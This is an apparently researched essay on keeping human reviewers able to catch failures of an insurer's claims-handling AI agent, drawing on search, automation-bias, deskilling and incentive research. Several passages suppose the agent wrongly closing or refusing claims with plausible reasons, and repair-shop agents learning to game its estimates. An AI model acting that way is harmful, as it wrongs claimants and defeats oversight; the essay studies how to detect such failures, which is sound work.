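A claim file stays on the screen until the reviewer closes it, whereas Mackworth's signals vanished if nobody saw them, so research on visual search is closer to the insurer's case. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports that in a study by Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searching images for targets missed 7% of them when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reports that when targets are rare, people inspect fewer objects and decide sooner that nothing is there.

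Professionals also miss more when what they are looking for is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the ordinary work of a hospital's screening service over nine months, slowly enough that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where cancer was common. The service's radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during ordinary work than the six did in that session. In North American screening, three or four women in every 1,000 have breast cancer, so the insurer's new kind of failure, at one claim in 1,000, is rarer still.

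Researchers also disagree about what causes this effect. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* notes that in some circumstances people miss rare targets because pressing the "absent" key has become a habit. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) had 60 people each search 1,420 displays of letters, and after a quarter of the displays asked them whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of their analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of the effect. That result relies on people's own reports during a tedious online task, and the minds of reviewers who settle whole claims may wander less.

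Attempts to fix the low-prevalence effect have mostly failed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several that did not remove it, including forcing people to wait before answering and showing them which parts of the image they had not looked at. Studies disagree about whether a second reader helps. *Errors in visual search* gives a possible reason why one might help only sometimes. People miss clearly visible targets almost at random, so another look can catch them, but they tend to miss the same hard-to-see targets again.

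Everyday errors may not keep the insurer's reviewers alert to new kinds of error. If the agent gets 5% of claims wrong, a reviewer who reads 14 claims a day meets an error most days. But Becker and colleagues asked people to search for two rare letters and planted extra examples, sometimes of only one letter. People became better at finding the planted letter and no better at finding the other. This suggests that meeting forged invoices every week does not prepare a reviewer for wrongly matched neighbours, and it limits what an organisation can achieve by planting known errors among real cases.

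If detection fell from 93% to 70%, as in Wolfe's experiment, the insurer would wait about a third longer to find a failure, or about 27 days instead of 20. That delay is tolerable. The larger danger is that reviewers will look straight at a failure and not recognise it, which the agent's own explanation makes more likely.

### When the agent's answer is on the screen

Automation bias may lead a reviewer to follow bad advice, or to overlook a problem because no warning appeared. Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey reviewed the research in 2010 and concluded that it affects experts as well as novices, and that neither training nor instructions prevent it. Reviewers are especially likely to overlook a new kind of failure, because nobody has built a warning for it.

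A wrong AI suggestion can greatly reduce a reviewer's accuracy. *The Institutional Window* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which inexperienced readers of medical images gave correct ratings 79.7% of the time when the AI's suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. In the cases where it was wrong, they would presumably have done far better with no suggestion.

Better AI can make people look less carefully. For *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua hired 181 professional recruiters to review 44 résumés each, with AI recommendations of differing quality. According to Collins's *Human-AI collaboration*, recruiters with the better AI spent less time on each résumé, followed its recommendations blindly and did not improve with practice, while those with the weaker AI stayed more alert and critical.

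By contrast, Agarwal and colleagues found in 2025 that people underused AI predictions, as radiologists had in the 2023 study, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. But the same people made less effort when the AI was confident, so a reviewer can distrust the agent in general and still skim the claims it is sure about. The paper also found that showing people the AI's prediction added almost nothing beyond the gain from choosing which cases to automate. The insurer therefore loses little if it hides the agent's decision from reviewers during the in-depth review. A reviewer who settles the burst-pipe claim from the file alone and then learns that the agent closed it as a duplicate has to explain why the two decisions differ.

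### The cost of paying people to stay attentive

If reviewers' attention fades, the insurer could try paying them to stay attentive. Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School argued in 2025 that this becomes more expensive as the AI system becomes more reliable, which they call the human-AI contracting paradox. The following example uses invented numbers and a payment rule that Yin, Su and Li analyse in a more general form in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026).

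Suppose a quick check costs the reviewer effort worth €0.90 and catches nine errors in ten. The insurer cannot see effort, so it pays a bonus whenever the final decision on a claim is right. A reviewer who skips the check and accepts the agent's answer still gets the bonus unless the agent was wrong. If the agent is wrong with probability *p*, checking raises the chance of a bonus by only 0.9*p*, so the bonus has to be at least 1/*p* to make checking worthwhile:

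- €20 a claim when the agent is wrong 5% of the time
- €100 a claim when it is wrong 1% of the time
- €1,000 a claim when it is wrong 0.1% of the time.

Now suppose each uncaught error costs the insurer €10,000. With the agent that is wrong 5% of the time, the insurer pays €20 a claim for checking and loses €50 on the errors that get through, for a total of €70. With the agent that is wrong 1% of the time, the total is €110 a claim with checking and €100 without, so the insurer would choose the worse agent. Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* lists this as one of three rational responses to the paradox. The others are to limit or delay adoption, and to rely on the AI alone and accept occasional failures.

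Yin and colleagues prove that when pay rises in proportion to accuracy, the cost of sustaining effort grows at least as fast as 1/*p*. More elaborate schemes that depend only on whether final answers are right also cost more as errors become rarer, but their proven minimum cost grows much more slowly, with the logarithm of 1/*p* when reviewers are indifferent to risk. As the error rate *p* falls from 5% to 0.1%, 1/*p* rises fiftyfold, while its logarithm little more than doubles.

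The paradox also depends on what the insurer can observe. If it paid reviewers only for errors they found, then with the agent that is wrong 1% of the time, a €100 reward for each confirmed error would give them the same reason to check, at an average cost of €0.90 a claim. The better agent would then cost the insurer about €11 a claim in total. But such a reward encourages reviewers to flag everything, and for a novel failure the insurer and the reviewer may disagree about whether there was an error. The insurer can also observe some effort directly, without inferring it from results, for example when its records show that a reviewer approved a claim in 1.2 seconds.

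Payment may also affect whether reviewers notice rare errors. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that paying people more for some targets than for others helped them find rare ones, but that how often a target appeared had a stronger effect than the reward.

Wharton also suggests choosing AI systems with predictable weaknesses, so that people know where to look. That would make everyday errors easier to catch, but it would not help with failures outside the known weaknesses and might even draw reviewers' attention away from them.

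### People and automatic monitors

The case for a human reserve depends on people noticing new kinds of failure better than automatic monitors do. There is little direct evidence for this, and some evidence against it.

People know things that nobody has put into a monitor, but they may not use that knowledge during a search. A former claims handler, for example, knows that a burst pipe can flood six flats. *How did I miss that?* reports an experiment that models how radiologists miss findings they were not looking for. People searched for some targets that they knew exactly and for others defined only by category. When the category targets were rare, people missed 37.5% of them, compared with 5% of the specific ones. An unlisted failure is vaguer than either, since the reviewer has only a general sense of what a fair settlement looks like. Training may help somewhat. *Improved X-ray baggage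 screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* reports a gain from practice that does not centre on particular targets, although baggage images are very different from insurance files.

Some failures do not show in any single case. Gaube and colleagues separate real-time oversight of individual outputs from systemic oversight, which uses data gathered over days or weeks. They give unfair treatment of a group as an example of a failure that needs systemic oversight. Suppose the agent refuses 6% of claims from one group of postcodes and 4% elsewhere, with a plausible reason each time. If that group makes a tenth of all claims, a program that counts every refusal has an 80% chance of detecting the difference, at the usual 5% significance level, in a little over a day. Reviewers who read 100 random claims a day would need about four months for the same chance, and would have to keep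 a tally.

Counting can also reveal failures that nobody predicted. Suppose the agent normally closes about 50 claims a day as duplicates, and the burst-pipe error adds ten. One day's total might not look unusual, but over a week there would be 420 closures instead of 350, an excess nearly four times the variation expected from chance. A monitor that tracked how often the agent took each kind of action would raise an alarm in about a week. Similarly, a count of the 2020 sepsis alerts would have shown the surge that the nurses complained about.

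Counts show only changes, so they cannot reveal an error that the agent has made since its first day, whereas reading the files can. Totals also jump for innocent reasons such as a storm, and an insurer that monitors 1,000 totals at the 5% level will get about 50 false alarms a day. Somebody still has to read the files to decide whether the extra closures are wrong.

Customer complaints are another source of warning. If one in five wrongly refused customers complains, there will be two complaints a day, while reviewers will find one case every 20 days in their random sample. But nobody complains about being overpaid, and some people with a valid claim give up without complaining.

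Reading files and counting the insurer's own decisions may not be enough when a failure arises between organisations. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, warn that failures can emerge from interactions between agents that no single organisation's controls can reach. Suppose repair shops used their own agents, which gradually learned how high an estimate the insurer's agent would accept. Each estimate would look normal, but average costs would rise slowly at all insurers together. A reviewer might notice by ringing a garage and asking what it charges cash customers for a bumper.

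The evidence favours having software do the counting and people find out what a change means, while people also keep reading a random sample for errors that cause no change. If the insurer commits all 50 of its hours to scheduled reading, nobody is free on the morning that duplicate closures jump. Moving ten hours from quick review would let reviewers read 20 of those closures in depth. If the burst-pipe error accounts for one closure in six, they should come across about three that day.

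## Judging how long unaided skill lasts

The reviewers who open those duplicate closures have to tell a sound decision from a bad one without the agent's help. They could do this when the insurer switched the agent on because they had settled claims for years. How long they can keep doing it depends on how fast they lose unaided skill, the ability to do or check the work without the AI system. Nobody seems to have measured this loss in people who review AI agents for a living. The nearest evidence comes from studies of doctors and airline pilots working without the automation they were used to.

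### Colonoscopy with the AI switched off

In a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI tools can now mark suspicious spots on the screen as the camera moves. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) reports on four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool at the end of 2021 as part of a randomised trial. The tool was then on or off depending on the date of the examination, so doctors still did many colonoscopies without it. The researchers compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from the three months before the tool arrived with 648 from the three months after. The 19 doctors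 had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years of experience on average. Their unaided detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The 95% confidence interval for the fall is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation.

The doctors may have lost skill, but they may also have tried less hard or examined different patients, and a before-and-after comparison cannot easily separate these explanations.

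The later patients included more men, who have more adenomas, but were also slightly younger, and younger people have fewer. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for sex and age and still found a clear fall in detection. But they could adjust only for what the records contained, and the records gave no reason for more than a third of the examinations. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres used the free capacity to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 to 1,382. People from further down a waiting list may have been less likely to have adenomas.

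The results with the tool switched on fit this explanation. In the later months, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies done with AI, lower than their unaided rate before the tool arrived. An earlier randomised trial had found that the same tool raised detection by about a fifth, so if neither the doctors nor the patients had changed, the rate with AI should have been about 34%. Detection may have been lowered both with and without AI because doctors looked less carefully all the time, or because patients had fewer adenomas to find.

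Lost effort is also hard to tell from lost skill. The doctors did nearly half of the later colonoscopies unaided, so they were not short of practice. Budzyń and colleagues argue, in answer to a different objection, that the skills of such experienced doctors are unlikely to change much over a few months. If so, the fall probably had more to do with attention than ability. Budzyń and colleagues also suggest that people who rely on a decision aid become less motivated and less focused when it is off, and they cite an experiment in which readers of mammograms detected less when they expected AI support. The difference matters to the insurer because learning that the agent is off may lead a reviewer to start looking hard again, but it will not remind them what a kitchen repair costs.

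Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a commentary for gastroenterologists, adds that nobody recorded how long the doctors spent inspecting the bowel as they withdrew the camera, which can strongly affect how much they find. Those times would have given some evidence of the doctors' effort.

The decline was largest where detection had been best. At one centre the detection rate fell about 12 points from 39.7%, while at the two weakest centres it fell much less. Budzyń and colleagues note that this could be regression to the mean, in which an unusually good result tends to be followed by a more ordinary one. That could explain why the best centres fell furthest, but not why detection fell at all four, since the researchers did not choose them for high detection rates beforehand.

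The doctors did not find fewer of the most dangerous growths. They found an average of 0.062 advanced adenomas per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after, and six cancers before and eight after. These numbers are small, but they suggest any loss was mainly in growths that are easier to overlook and less urgent to remove.

### A trial that took the AI away again

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 colonoscopies in each phase. The seven classed as inexperienced had done 100 to 1,000 colonoscopies before the trial, and the other six had done more than 1,000. The table gives the share of colonoscopies in which the doctors found at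 least one polyp (a growth on the bowel wall) of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI was removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

Only the inexperienced doctors' gain while using AI was statistically significant. Pedersen and colleagues found no significant difference in either group between the phases before and after AI, and conclude that the doctors neither gained nor lost unaided skill. Three of the experienced doctors did better after the AI phase than before it, and three did worse.

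The Norwegian result contradicts the Polish one less directly than the headlines suggest, because the two studies measured different things. The Polish study counted laboratory-confirmed adenomas of any size. The Norwegian study counted polyps that the doctor judged by eye to be at least 5 millimetres across, so it can't show whether doctors had begun to miss smaller ones. AI tools help most with small growths. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) describes a trial of 685 patients in which the gain from AI came mainly from adenomas under 10 millimetres. Doctors who had come to rely on AI might therefore miss more small growths but still find the larger ones, which would fit both the Norwegian result and the steady count of advanced adenomas in Poland.

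The doctors' exposure to AI also differed. The Polish doctors were using AI on some days and not others when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may disappear once the tool is gone, but their design could easily miss a brief one. The experienced doctors did about 174 colonoscopies each in the last phase. If their detection had been ten points lower in the first 20, the average for the whole phase would have dropped by only about one point. A brief dip may not matter much in a career, but the insurer's reviewers would be in it during the first days after a halt, when the queue of claims is growing fastest.

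The experienced Norwegian doctors may also have relied on the tool very little. Their detection did not improve when they had it, and Pedersen and colleagues note that experienced doctors may be less enthusiastic about such software and that some found its sound signal disturbing. A person who ignores an aid keeps practising, so the result for these six is weak evidence about people who depend on one.

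Finally, a trial that is too small can miss a real loss. Pedersen and colleagues sized theirs to detect a five-point rise with AI, not a fall after its removal. A rough calculation, which ignores differences between individual doctors, gives the trial about a nine in ten chance of detecting a six-point fall among the experienced doctors, the size of the one in Poland. For a three-point fall, the chance was about one in three. The inexperienced group did 476 colonoscopies in the last phase, and three of its doctors did 25 or fewer each, so the trial would have missed even a six-point fall in that group about four times in ten.

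Among experienced doctors, the Norwegian data are compatible with anything from a five-point fall in unaided detection to a rise of about two points. The Polish data are compatible with a fall of about two points or more. A true loss of two to five points would fit both studies, if their measures of detection are comparable.

Okumura, Kudo and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, followed doctors at one centre for three years. According to an author commentary (2026), they put AI tools in half of the centre's examination rooms and analysed 4,712 colonoscopies, half of them without AI, by 53 doctors. Unaided detection did not decline. Doctors whose detection rate had been 25% or higher before the tool arrived kept improving in their unaided work, and the others showed no significant change. But Pedersen and colleagues object that doctors also learn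 from experience over three years, so ordinary improvement could hide a loss of skill.

Patient differences are also a problem here. Okumura and colleagues matched the two groups on recorded characteristics, but the unaided group still had 31 invasive cancers against 16 in the AI group. In *Reply to Henry and East*, they attribute this mainly to unmeasured differences. They also say that studies of deskilling vary too much in period, population and method to allow a definitive conclusion, which seems right. Sánchez similarly treats the Polish result as a signal that calls for better studies. In colonoscopy, then, a small and possibly temporary loss of skill is plausible, but a large, lasting one among experienced doctors looks unlikely over the periods studied.

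### What pilots forget

Colonoscopy involves handling an instrument, searching an image and recognising what is there, and we cannot tell from a detection rate which of these skills has declined. Researchers can study pilots' skills separately because an aircraft has different automatic systems for steering, navigating and reporting faults.

The distinction between hand-eye skills and thinking skills goes back to a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer, which *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) summarises. Participants trained until they were proficient at flying on instruments, then stopped flying for four months and were tested again. They had kept most of their ability to scan the instruments and handle the controls, but their thinking skills had deteriorated significantly, including remembering the steps of a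 procedure, keeping track of which ones remain, picturing where the aircraft is, and recognising that something is abnormal.

Airline pilots fly regularly, so Casner and colleagues studied how flying with automation affects them. They put 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours, in a simulator for about five hours. The pilots flew part of the time with the autopilot on and at other times steered by hand, using either a display that told them which control movements to make or only the basic instruments.

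The pilots' hand-flying held up well. Only two of the 16 ever practised with both the autopilot and the guiding display off, but when the group flew towards the airport on basic instruments, they strayed from the assigned course once in 48 opportunities. They missed five of 48 assigned altitudes by more than 300 feet, compared with one of 48 on autopilot. Casner and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the kinds of control in this phase, but a study with so few pilots could have missed a moderate one.

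The pilots had trouble when they had to do the thinking themselves. They missed five of 32 assigned altitudes when navigating by radio beacons without the flight computer, by an average of nearly 4,700 feet, compared with about 730 feet when flying by hand from basic instruments. An error of 4,700 feet is too large to come from clumsy steering. The pilot probably forgot a step or lost track of the plan.

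The researchers also switched off the system that warns of instrument faults, without telling the pilots, and then introduced three faults. In two, one of the pilot's own instruments was wrong while the others in the cockpit were correct. In the third, a blocked air sensor made every speed reading wrong in the same way, so comparing the speed indicators would not reveal the fault. The insurer's burst-pipe claims are similarly difficult because all the matching details point to the wrong answer. Casner and colleagues saw more frequent and more serious problems in tasks such as recognizing instrument failures than in hand-flying.

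They also asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. With the autopilot on, the pilots' thoughts were unrelated to the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew by hand on basic instruments. Pilots whose minds wandered more under automation tended to do worse on the thinking tasks. Casner and colleagues infer that these skills may last if pilots actively follow what the automation is doing. That would be encouraging for the insurer, because it suggests that attentive review is a kind of practice. But some pilots may be less careful than others, which would make them both more likely to daydream and worse at navigating.

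Nobody had tested the study's 16 volunteers before they got used to automation, so some of their weaknesses may predate it. Some of the gap between their manual and mental skills may also come from differences in practice, since 11 of them at least sometimes flew with the autopilot off but none still practised navigating by radio beacon. The 1971 experiment supports the idea that the kind of skill matters too, because everyone in it went the same four months without practice.

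Precise measurements show that hand-flying skill does fade. Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016), in *Flying the Needles*, had 126 randomly selected airline pilots fly a precision approach to a runway by hand and scored how far they strayed from the ideal path. The sample was split equally between long-haul and short-haul pilots, and between captains and first officers. Long-haul pilots, who make only a few flights a month, did worse than short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted performance better than total flying experience or the time since flight school. Gan and Gan report that in simulator tests by Ebbatson and colleagues in 2010, airline pilots' manual handling was also related to how much they had flown recently. Casner and colleagues counted only large deviations, so they could have missed a modest loss of precision in their pilots.

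Airlines and pilots choose who flies long-haul, so the two groups in these comparisons could differ in ways other than practice. Still, if experience alone preserved the skill, a captain with thousands more hours than a first officer should have an advantage, but Haslbeck and Hoermann found that recent flying mattered more. For the insurer, a reviewer's 20 years in the claims department may be a poor guide to how well that person could settle a claim now.

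The insurer cannot find out by asking, either. Flight Safety Foundation's *Diminishing Skills?* describes a study in which 30 airline pilots flew five basic manoeuvres on instruments without automation. The pilots believed they had kept a high degree of skill, but they flew all five below the standard that the United States requires for an airline transport pilot's certificate. This makes their confidence look unreliable, though it does not prove that they had lost skill, because pilots usually prepare for a certification test and these pilots were tested without notice.

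### From flying to office work

Claims work is nearly all thinking. A claims handler reads a file, remembers what the policy excludes, compares the repair with others and notices what is missing. Research suggests that people lose such skills faster than physical ones when they don't use them. Gan and Gan cite a 1998 review by Arthur and colleagues that found this for cognitive skills and those requiring accuracy. They also cite a 2020 review of safety-critical professions by Vlasblom and colleagues, which found that retention depended on how thorough the first training was, on later practice or refresher courses, and on how complex the task was.

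We should be careful about applying this to reviewers. Research on decay usually looks at people who stop doing a task, whereas a reviewer still reads claims every day. That reading may preserve their knowledge of the policy terms, but they may get worse at estimating a repair from scratch because they always see the agent's figure. The colonoscopy studies may also understate how much skill reviewers will lose. The tools in those studies only marked spots on a screen, while the doctor held the instrument and made the diagnosis. The insurer's agent does the entire job, so its reviewers get less practice than the Polish or Norwegian doctors did.

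Detection in Poland fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, or by about a fifth. If reviewers' unaided ability fell by the same proportion, those who could catch half of the affected claims would catch about 39%. In the earlier example of a failure that affects one claim in 1,000, the average wait for the first find would rise from 20 days to about 25. The insurer could tolerate that delay. But the reviewers would also have to settle claims themselves once the agent had stopped, and losses in speed and judgement would slow that work while 10,000 claims a day were arriving.

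### Never learning the work

The doctors and pilots in these studies had all learned to work unaided before researchers tested them, so they had a skill to lose. The Polish doctors had decades of experience, Okumura and colleagues excluded examinations by novices, and even the inexperienced Norwegian doctors had done at least 100 colonoscopies. All 16 of Casner's pilots said they had received considerable training in hand-flying and radio navigation. By contrast, someone who joins the insurer in year five and has only ever approved the agent's decisions has not learned to make those decisions unaided.

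The two problems need different remedies. A person who once knew the work can often recover it with some practice, and the 1971 experiment suggests that well-learned control skills may need only a little. Someone who never learned it needs the full training, which takes a claims handler months or years and usually has to come from an experienced colleague. Testing the same reviewers every year will also reveal the first problem, but it may miss the second because the people who pass the test are the ones who leave.

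Suppose the insurer has 20 reviewers who all used to settle claims, and each year 15% of the team leaves and is replaced by people who have never settled one. Suppose also that former claims handlers catch half of the bad decisions they read, and the newcomers catch a fifth. Even if nobody forgets anything, after five years only 44% of the team will be former claims handlers, and the team's average detection rate will have fallen from 50% to 33%. After ten years it will be about 26%. This is a larger fall than the Polish one. The detection rate for newcomers is invented, and the result depends heavily on it.

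The Norwegian trial gives the most useful evidence on whether working with AI also teaches beginners the skill. Pedersen and colleagues expected doctors to do better with AI and to stay better after it was removed. The inexperienced doctors did improve with AI, by nearly eight points. In the last phase, without AI, their raw figure was still higher than in the first phase, but after adjusting for changes in their patients, the researchers found almost no difference. The tool had helped them find more polyps without measurably teaching them to find more on their own, though the last phase included so few colonoscopies that the trial could have missed a modest lasting gain.

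Some evidence points the other way. In *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) looked back at the later work of six doctors, some trained with AI detection and others conventionally, and concluded that AI in early training improved the quality of later colonoscopies. With only six doctors, though, one talented trainee could account for the result.

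For office work, the closest evidence concerns programmers. Gan and Gan cite experimental evidence from Shen and Tamkin (2026) that AI assistance can affect how people learn a programming library, a collection of ready-made code. Outcomes varied with how people used the assistant. Gan and Gan rightly treat this as evidence about how people acquire a skill, not how quickly they lose one. At the insurer, the way trainees use the agent might matter as much as whether they use it. A trainee who settles a claim and then compares the result with the agent's has to think about the repair, while one who reads the agent's answer first may only have to agree with it.

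The usual order of automation makes the problem worse. Claims departments have traditionally started beginners on simple claims, such as a cracked windscreen or a stolen bicycle, and moved them on to burst pipes and disputed liability as they learned. Simple claims are also the easiest to automate, so the agent takes them first. The insurer may keep its experienced handlers on difficult claims for years and see no loss of ability, while no beginners are learning the work. Catalini and colleagues warned about this missing junior loop. A company can hire fewer beginners for several years before it runs short of experts, and by then the experts who could have taught beginners are leaving.

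It is less clear that beginners must learn by doing the routine work. Gan and Gan cite a 2011 medical education study by McGaghie and colleagues, in which simulation combined with deliberate practice outperformed traditional clinical training for specific skills. The insurer could use its millions of closed claims as exercises, with trainees settling them without seeing the original decisions. But Gan and Gan caution that someone has to check, for each task, whether designed exercises cover the range of cases found in ordinary work. Old claims, for example, would include few bumpers with sensors.

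It is also unclear whether beginners should learn to produce settlements or to judge other people's, which is a different activity. It is reasonable to assume that people learn to judge mainly by producing, but this is still an assumption. Shen and Tamkin's experiments don't show whether it holds for claims reviewers. Neither do the colonoscopy studies, because the doctor who examines the patient also decides what the spot on the screen is.

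### How fast, and in whom

No one can yet give the insurer a rate of decay, because the studies compare only two or three points in time, a few months to a few years apart. A straight line through the two Polish figures implies that after about 14 months experienced doctors would find no adenomas without the tool's help, which is absurd and which the three-year results contradict. Most likely any loss is quick at first and then levels off, or depends on how much unaided work people continue to do, but the colonoscopy studies cannot show which.

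There is better evidence on which skills fade. Handling and steering last longest in people who learned them well. The ability to remember procedures, keep track of a changing situation and recognise that something is wrong fades sooner, and the 1971 experiment found a significant loss after four months of complete inactivity. A reviewer who still reads claims should do better than that, though no one knows by how much. The insurer should therefore worry more about whether reviewers can still work a claim through from the bare file than about whether they can still use the payment system.

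The evidence on who loses the most skill is thin and partly contradictory. In the Polish study, the detection rate fell far more among the five women than among the 14 men, but the women started much higher and both groups ended at 22.4%. Chance could explain much of this difference, and Budzyń and colleagues call for more research before anyone draws a conclusion. Among pilots, recent practice has been a better guide to retained skill than seniority. Nobody has followed people who began their careers with AI, and tested them unaided, for long enough to say what they can do.

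Two gaps in these studies matter most for a reserve. All of them tested people on things they already knew to look for, such as adenomas, altitudes and faulty instruments, and none measured the ability to notice a kind of error that no one had described to them. None involved an AI agent that does the entire task. Before the agent takes over, the insurer can fill part of the second gap by having its claims staff settle a few hundred closed files unaided and recording the results and the time each file took. Without that record, if reviewers do badly in year three, the insurer will not know whether they have become worse or the claims have become harder, which is the same difficulty the Polish researchers faced.

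## Setting how much unaided practice to keep

Without a measured rate of decay, the insurer cannot calculate exactly how many claims its reviewers should settle by hand. The answer depends mainly on whether reading the agent's decisions counts as practice, since reviewers already do that all day.

### Whether reviewing is practice

The formula that Singh and colleagues give for the upkeep of skill balances what a worker learns on the cases they work on against what they forget on the cases left to the AI. With *p* now standing for the AI's failure rate, *f* for the rate of learning and *g* for the rate of erosion, the share of cases a reviewer has to work on to stay level is

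$$h = \frac{g}{fp + g}.$$

With *f* = 0.2 and *g* = 0.05, the reviewer has to work on 71% of cases if the AI fails 10% of the time, and on 96% if it fails 1% of the time. These values of *f* and *g* are illustrative, and nobody has measured them for claims review. Only their ratio matters, and changing it does not help much. If people learned ten times as fast as they forgot, instead of four times, the reviewer would still have to work on 91% of cases at a 1% failure rate.

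*The Institutional Window* applies the same formula to five occupations, using its own rough values. It concludes that a radiology department would have to let its radiologists read more than nine in ten scans without decisive help from the machine, a condition under which no hospital would buy the software.

That conclusion rests on the assumption that people learn nothing from a case the AI got right. *The Institutional Window* also relaxes it. Let *k* be how much a person learns from checking a correct output, compared with handling a failure, so that 0 means nothing and 1 means just as much. The share becomes

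$$h = \frac{g}{f\,(k + p(1-k)) + g}.$$

The table uses the same rates, *f* = 0.2 and *g* = 0.05.

| What checking a correct output teaches, compared with handling a failure | Share needed if the AI fails 10% of the time | Share needed if it fails 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71% | 96% |
| A tenth as much | 57% | 70% |
| A quarter as much | 43% | 49% |
| Half as much | 31% | 33% |
| Just as much | 20% | 20% |

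If checking teaches half as much as handling a failure, the reviewer with the more reliable AI needs to work on a third of the cases instead of nearly all of them. The AI's reliability also makes little difference. The amount of practice needed therefore depends almost entirely on *k*, which *The Institutional Window* calls the most valuable parameter to estimate directly.

It puts *k* near zero, citing the experiment in which inexperienced readers of mammograms did far worse when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The experiment shows that a suggestion can sway a reader's judgement, but it did not measure what readers learn from checking. The Norwegian colonoscopy trial is more relevant because its inexperienced doctors worked with AI for months and showed no measurable gain in skill afterwards. But the trial was small, and the doctors were also handling the instrument themselves.

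The value of *k* probably depends on how people review, since a reviewer who settles a claim before seeing the agent's figure has to think it through. The insurer therefore has some control over *k*, but not over how fast people forget.

The last row of the table also describes a reviewer who settles claims from the file alone. Without the agent's help, each of those claims gives as much practice as an agent failure would. At these rates of learning and forgetting, a reviewer who reads 14 claims a day should settle about three of them unaided, however reliable the agent becomes. If people learned only as fast as they forgot, the number would be seven, and if they learned ten times as fast as they forgot, it would be just over one.

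The formula has two limits that matter for the insurer. It treats skill as one quantity, although pilots kept their hand-flying skills while losing track of where the aircraft was. It also gives only the amount of practice needed to keep a reviewer at their present level, which may be too low. In the version by Singh and colleagues, if the AI fails 1% of the time and *f* is 0.2, a worker who takes part in every case closes only about 0.2% of the gap between their skill and the AI's each period. A beginner who learns only by reviewing a reliable agent would hardly improve.

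### Why a better checker leaves less skill behind

Gan and Gan ask how much skill a well-run organisation would choose to keep. In their model, people look for one specified kind of error with the help of an automated checker that sometimes stops working. The organisation bears the whole cost of every error that gets through and knows that skill fades.

People detect more errors when they have more evidence, and the evidence comes from three sources that add together: what anybody could see without special training, what trained people can see, and what the checker reports. Gan and Gan measure all three on one scale. If people may wrongly flag 5% of sound cases, the share of errors they detect is

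$$\Phi\left(\sqrt{B + K + G} - 1.645\right),$$

where *B* is the untrained evidence, *K* is skill, *G* is what the checker contributes and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, which turns a score into a probability. They set *B* at 0.25, so untrained people without a checker detect about 13% of errors.

Extra evidence helps less when people already have a lot of it. With a weak checker (*G* = 2.25), raising skill from 0 to 1 lifts detection from about 47% to 59%. With a strong checker (*G* = 16), the same increase in skill lifts detection from 99.1% to 99.4%. If the checker fails, *G* drops to zero and the same increase helps far more, lifting detection from 13% to 30%.

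The organisation decides in each period how much to invest in skill. It loses 15% of its existing skill every period and can replace it through training or by keeping some routine work for people to practise on, which is slower than automating that work. A working checker has a 3% chance of failing in the next period, so most of the benefit from today's investment comes while the checker still works. With a strong checker that benefit is tiny, and the organisation stops investing in skill.

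Gan and Gan simulated three organisations that differed only in their checker. Each organisation went through a long period without a failure, and then its checker stopped working.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Skill kept | Detection while it works | At first failure | After 1 period | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak | 100% | 5.12 | 86.8% | 75.0% | 75.6% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
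| Intermediate | 31% | 2.46 | 91.1% | 50.0% | 56.7% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
| Strong | 0% | 0.48 | 99.3% | 21.5% | 36.2% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

The organisation with the strong checker drops routine practice and keeps a little training, because the first units of training cost less than practice. When the checker fails, this organisation detects fewer than a third as many errors as the one with the weak checker. The gap starts at more than 53 percentage points and shrinks to about 15 after five periods and 6 after ten. Interruptions in the simulation last about eight periods on average, so many would end before the organisation had caught up.

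Nobody in this model is complacent. Over a long history of working and broken periods, the organisation with the strong checker misses 8.8% of errors, compared with 15.0% for the one with the weak checker, and its total costs are less than half as high. But most of its misses come at the worst time, during interruptions, when 41.3% of errors get through, compared with 23.0% for the other organisation. The insurer's finance director could defend that choice on average results.

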